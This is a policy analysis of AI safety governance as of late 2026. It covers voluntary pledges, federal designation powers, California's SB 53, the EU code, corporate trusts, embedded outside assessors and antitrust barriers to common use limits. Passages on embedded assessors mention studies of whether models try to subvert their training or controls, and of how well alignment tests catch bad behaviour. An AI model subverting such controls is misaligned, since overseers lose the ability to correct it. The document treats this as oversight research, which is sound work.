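The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, commits signatories to less than companies' Seoul pledges did two and a half years earlier. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, whereas in Seoul companies had accepted a deadline and promised to set their own thresholds. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but not in Paris, and neither the United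 States nor China signed the Paris Call.

### Whether such promises outlast the government that asked for them

The 2023 White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. Biden left office before Congress had passed any, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Nobody was enforcing the commitments, so he did not need to revoke them. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a reference to them from its website. After a watchdog group noticed, the company said it still stood by them, and its May 2025 scaling policy cited both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The introduction to the 2026 version mentions California's SB 53 but neither set of commitments.

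No study scored the companies both before and after Biden left office, so nobody can show that they did less afterward. OpenAI's 83% score came seven months into Trump's term, so at least some of the promised work had survived the change of president or had become ordinary practice that companies would have continued anyway.

The Seoul commitments did better. Britain, which hosted the summit with South Korea, changed its government six weeks later, and companies published most of their frameworks after that. They had promised a specific document by a specific date, and California and the European Union later wrote similar requirements into law. An agreement can also survive a change of government if the office that made it still exists. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to their models for testing. Trump's officials renamed the institute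 and changed its priorities, but both companies kept working with it.

A new government can also ask for the opposite of what the last one wanted. Biden's White House asked Anthropic to be careful. Trump's Pentagon asked it to drop its limits, and other Trump officials later asked it to hire auditors. A company that adopts a rule mainly to please one administration has little reason to keep it under the next. Companies may keep the auditors promised under the Accord even after the president loses interest, if customers, insurers or investors come to rely on the auditors' reports. Otherwise, the companies could dismiss them after January 2029 without breaking any law.

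## Arrangements that could keep companies both independent and accountable

A company can drop a rule because an official threatened the company or because its own managers found the rule too expensive. Shielding the company from officials addresses only the first problem. An arrangement therefore has to stop governments from using threats to change a company's rules, and also stop the company from ignoring or rewriting those rules at will.

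### Changing the law on designations

Congress could undo much of the D.C. Circuit's September ruling by amending Section 4713 to require hostile intent. Only a supplier that meant to harm the government, or that deceived it, would then count as a supply chain risk. In her dissent, as quoted by CCIA, Judge Henderson wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" its product.

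An honest supplier can still leave a commander without a working tool, so the department would need another way to keep an unsuitable product out of a particular system. Congress could give it a milder power to exclude the product without calling the supplier a security threat or affecting the supplier's other customers.

The 2018 law already provides for advance notice to suppliers, and TechNet explains that it offers two routes for excluding a product. Under the first, the secretary of war, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can issue a broad order to exclude or remove a product, but only after consulting the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, and giving the supplier 30 days to respond. Under the second, Section 4713, one agency can act alone. Hegseth used this route and skipped its 30-day notice by claiming urgency. Congress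 could require the council's review before any agency designates an American company, and could limit an urgent exclusion to one named system for 30 days. Because the council's members all work for the president, these changes would slow a determined administration but not stop it.

Fuller court review would help more. Challenges under Section 4713 go straight to an appeals court, which works from the agency's record and hears no witnesses. A trial judge could order officials to hand over documents and answer questions about their motives, and the two courts disagreed about Hegseth's motives. Congress could also suspend any penalty that reaches beyond the agency's own systems until a judge has ruled on it. But judges might keep deferring to the military under any procedure Congress gives them.

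A neutral body could settle disputes about what a use limit means. The Pentagon already has one for ordinary contracts, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals. A contractor usually has to keep working while the board considers a dispute, and a similar rule would help commanders who fear losing a model in the middle of an operation. A similar panel whose members hold security clearances could decide whether a planned project falls within a limit. The existing board might not have been able to hear Anthropic's case, because the 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of agreement largely outside the ordinary procurement rules. A panel would not have ended that dispute anyway, because Hegseth and Amodei mostly agreed about what the two limits meant but disagreed about whether they should exist.

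These reforms do well on the threat test. In the earlier illustration, a company gains $0.8 billion in trust and business by refusing a demand and loses a contract worth $0.1 billion. If a $2 billion penalty has a 40% chance of standing, the expected cost of refusing is $0.9 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the company gives in. If the reforms cut that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to $0.3 billion and the company keeps its rule. The reforms do nothing on the rewrite test, because a company that is safe from designation can still drop its limit at any time.

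### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes a company's published promises enforceable. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must not make materially false statements about how they manage those risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

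Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February, when it gave up its general promise to pause, would be lawful under this rule. Since Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for their legal duties, a breach of their more ambitious voluntary frameworks isn't automatically a breach of SB 53.

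The fine is also tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company would worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity.

An early dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong cyber skills with long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording, which OpenAI had written, was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the group could do little but complain. Companies may learn more about how seriously California takes their safeguards from its November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

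New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

The EU has more power over developers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice published that July sets out one way to meet them. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, follow it, and usually bring in independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act. The Commission can judge a company's safeguards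 inadequate even if the company followed its own framework. It can fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it could not impose such fines until August 2, 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge.

None of these laws protects a company's limit on surveillance by the US government. The state laws and the EU's safety chapter deal mainly with large-scale risks from the models themselves, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A legislature could fill part of the gap by requiring developers to publish their use limits, including any exceptions they grant to governments, and to announce changes before they take effect.

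Federal officials have tried to remove the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to look at withholding some broadband funds from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. If Congress replaced SB 53 with an equivalent federal duty, companies' promises would still be binding, but the government enforcing them would be the same one that buys the models. Without a replacement, the promises would be voluntary again in the United States.

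### Who controls the company

A company's governing documents can give decisions about its rules to people who don't profit from breaking them. Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they elect most of its board, and some Risk Reports need their approval.

Trustees who own no shares can resist a threat to the share price more easily than founders can. But they choose directors rather than run the company, and those directors may agree with management. In February, the board weakened the promise to pause even after consulting the trust. The trust's powers aren't permanent either. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

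A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. Since the reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation has been able to appoint and remove the business's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. To win the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI also agreed that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

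Those terms give OpenAI an outside enforcer that Anthropic's trust lacks. However, the foundation owned about a quarter of the business after the reorganisation, so it profits when the business does, and the two boards began with almost the same members. The enforcers are also politicians, so an attorney general who disliked one of OpenAI's use limits would have a ready way to pressure the company.

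Having public shareholders gives Anthropic new legal duties as well as new risks. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face a securities fraud suit, which makes careless promises more expensive. It also has to disclose events that matter to investors, so an official's threat to ruin the company is harder to keep quiet. It might not have to disclose a small, private concession to the same official.

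Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue if they think directors have failed to weigh its public purpose properly. They need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public who was tracked using the company's models could not bring that suit. Having public shareholders also gives officials another way to put pressure on the company, because a hostile post from an official can cut its market value by billions of dollars in an afternoon.

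### Assessors inside the company

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices. The researchers check the companies' claims about risk, including evidence the companies won't publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and set out what evaluators need, including financial independence from the company. 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR staff get company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. It keeps the six separate from the rest of METR because METR also works with other developers.

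METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to cut information in categories agreed beforehand, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories. METR may then say publicly what access it actually had.

Both companies had wanted more control than this over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the companies sought significant control because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both wanted strict control until at least October 5. Anthropic told Reuters that it still approves reports by firms new to the work.

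OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two assessors' conditions in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
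|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they examine | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
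| What the company can cut | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can still disclose | The access it had and its view of the cuts | How the cuts limit its conclusions | Requests OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected its conclusions |

Transluce writes that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms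 it or Apollo establishes it some other way. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

I worry more about the ban on publishing results about internal-only models than about the missing Slack messages, because OpenAI could keep a bad result private by never releasing the model. But Transluce will send its complete findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on them.

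METR's work at Anthropic already shows that outside assessors can challenge a company's safety claims. In an October review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have blocked publication under the older terms that governed this review, but it cut nothing. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a finding that a company assessing itself would be slow to publish.

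On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it could redact anything non-public, which is broader than the agreed categories in its October announcement. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word that the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

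*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not, citing METR's social ties with people at AI companies and arguing that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. That conclusion is too strong, since Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR has since contradicted the company in public. Still, the arrangement is weaker than the resident bank examiners Anthropic compares it to, because Anthropic can end it by letting a contract lapse and a bank can't remove its examiners that way.

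Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If so, two competent assessors could disagree about the same model, and a company that chooses its own assessor could pick the more lenient one.

Assessors can also become dependent on whoever funds them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and office costs, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better and has promised a proposal on government support by December 15. Government funding would make assessors less dependent on companies but more dependent on officials, who might want a company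 to drop a particular rule. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund that neither companies nor officials control, would avoid both kinds of dependence.

Assessors do best on the rewrite test, because they make it harder for a company to secretly ignore a promise. They help much less with the threat test, because they study models and safeguards, and none of the announced projects covers military use limits. Since METR doesn't see customer data, it might not notice if Anthropic quietly relaxed a limit for the Pentagon.

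### Common limits and antitrust

A company can keep refusing more easily if its rivals have the same rule. Suppose two suppliers, Cedar and Dogwood, both forbid mass surveillance, and the Pentagon offers work worth 10 to whichever one drops the limit. If both hold out, the Pentagon accepts the limit and each earns 5. If only one yields, it earns 10 and the other, punished for refusing, loses 3. If both yield, they split the work but lose some trust, so each ends up with 3.

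Each company then does better by yielding, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 5 if the other refuses, and 3 instead of losing 3 if the other yields. So both yield and get 3 each, though they would have got 5 each if both had refused. Now suppose both have adopted a common standard, and breaking it carries a penalty of 7 through lost certification or fines. If the other company refuses, yielding gets 3 and refusing gets 5. If the other yields, yielding loses 4 and refusing loses 3. Each company now does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

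Companies can't safely impose that cost on each other, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The lawyers were boycotting a government customer, as AI companies would be. The AI companies would have a better case because they wouldn't be trying to raise prices, but few general counsels would want to rely on that distinction.

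On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will have to prove an actual agreement, and courts usually require more evidence than similar public statements. But the companies have to pay lawyers, and their executives now have a reason to avoid discussing common limits.

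Joint standards could give officials another means of pressure, because the executive branch would grant the antitrust waiver and also enforces antitrust law. An administration that wanted a surveillance limit removed could deny the waiver or investigate companies for jointly refusing to remove the limit.

Competitors may lobby together for a law, because the First Amendment protects joint petitions to the government. An independent standards body could publish a model surveillance clause that each company decides separately whether to adopt. This also carries less legal risk than an agreement between companies, but a company under pressure could drop the clause as freely as it adopted it. A legislature can set both the common limit and the penalty for breaking it without any such agreement.

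### A demand to remove a surveillance limit

Suppose Congress and the states adopted the best version of these arrangements, and the Department of War then asked Cedar to drop its limit. The department has bought phone location records for two million Americans from a data broker and wants to match the records to the phone owners' names.

Officials first argue that the plan isn't mass surveillance. The cleared panel examines it and decides within two weeks that it is. Meanwhile, Cedar keeps supplying the department for everything else, so no operation loses its tools.

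The department may now stop buying from Cedar and keep the existing model for a year while it changes supplier. It also threatens a designation, which would require it to give 30 days' notice, go through the interagency council and show that Cedar was hostile or deceptive. That would be hard because Cedar stated its limit in the contract and repeated it in writing. A judge could suspend any measure aimed at Cedar's private customers. Cedar risks losing its military sales, perhaps $100 million a year, but probably not the rest of its business.

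Cedar's chief executive might still want the $100 million. To drop the limit openly, Cedar would have to give 60 days' public notice with reasons and get approval from directors chosen by trustees who own no shares. An assessor with access to the correspondence could say whether the stated reason was the real one. If Cedar dropped the limit secretly, it would risk a fine. With a fine of 2% of Cedar's $20 billion revenue, or $400 million, and a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost would be $200 million, twice what Cedar would gain in a year.

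So the limit probably survives, but the surveillance might still go ahead, because the department can buy from Dogwood, which may never have adopted the common clause. Abiri writes that even the most principled corporate document "cannot constrain state power", and protecting the company well doesn't change that. Only a law limiting what the department itself may do, like the bills in Congress, would cover every supplier.

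Officials could also avoid the procedure by leaving the designation alone and sending Cedar a secret export letter about its next model, without mentioning surveillance. Cedar would understand why it received the letter, but might struggle to prove the reason in court. The reforms would need to require published reasons and quick review by a judge for export letters too.

The table scores each arrangement by its design and, where it exists, its record up to December 2026.

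| Arrangement | Threat test | Rewrite test | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent, notice and full court review | Strong | None | Officials use another power, or judges defer to them |
| Neutral panel for disputes over use limits | Partial | Weak: it can hold both sides to the wording while the contract lasts | The government rejects the limit itself |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Weak | Partial | The company rewrites its framework, or Congress overrides the law |
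| EU code of practice | Weak | Partial, potentially strong | Slow enforcement; no cover for military use |
| Anthropic's trust | Partial | Partial | Trustees go along with management |
| OpenAI's foundation | Partial | Partial | Overlapping boards and a large financial stake |
| Embedded assessors | Weak | Partial | Redactions, narrow access or a contract that lapses |
| Voluntary joint standards | Partial | Weak | An antitrust suit, or one supplier that stays out |
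| Common limits set by statute | Strong | Strong | The legislature never acts, or sets weak limits |
| The combination in Cedar's case | Strong against designation, partial against export letters | Strong | The government buys from a supplier without the limit |
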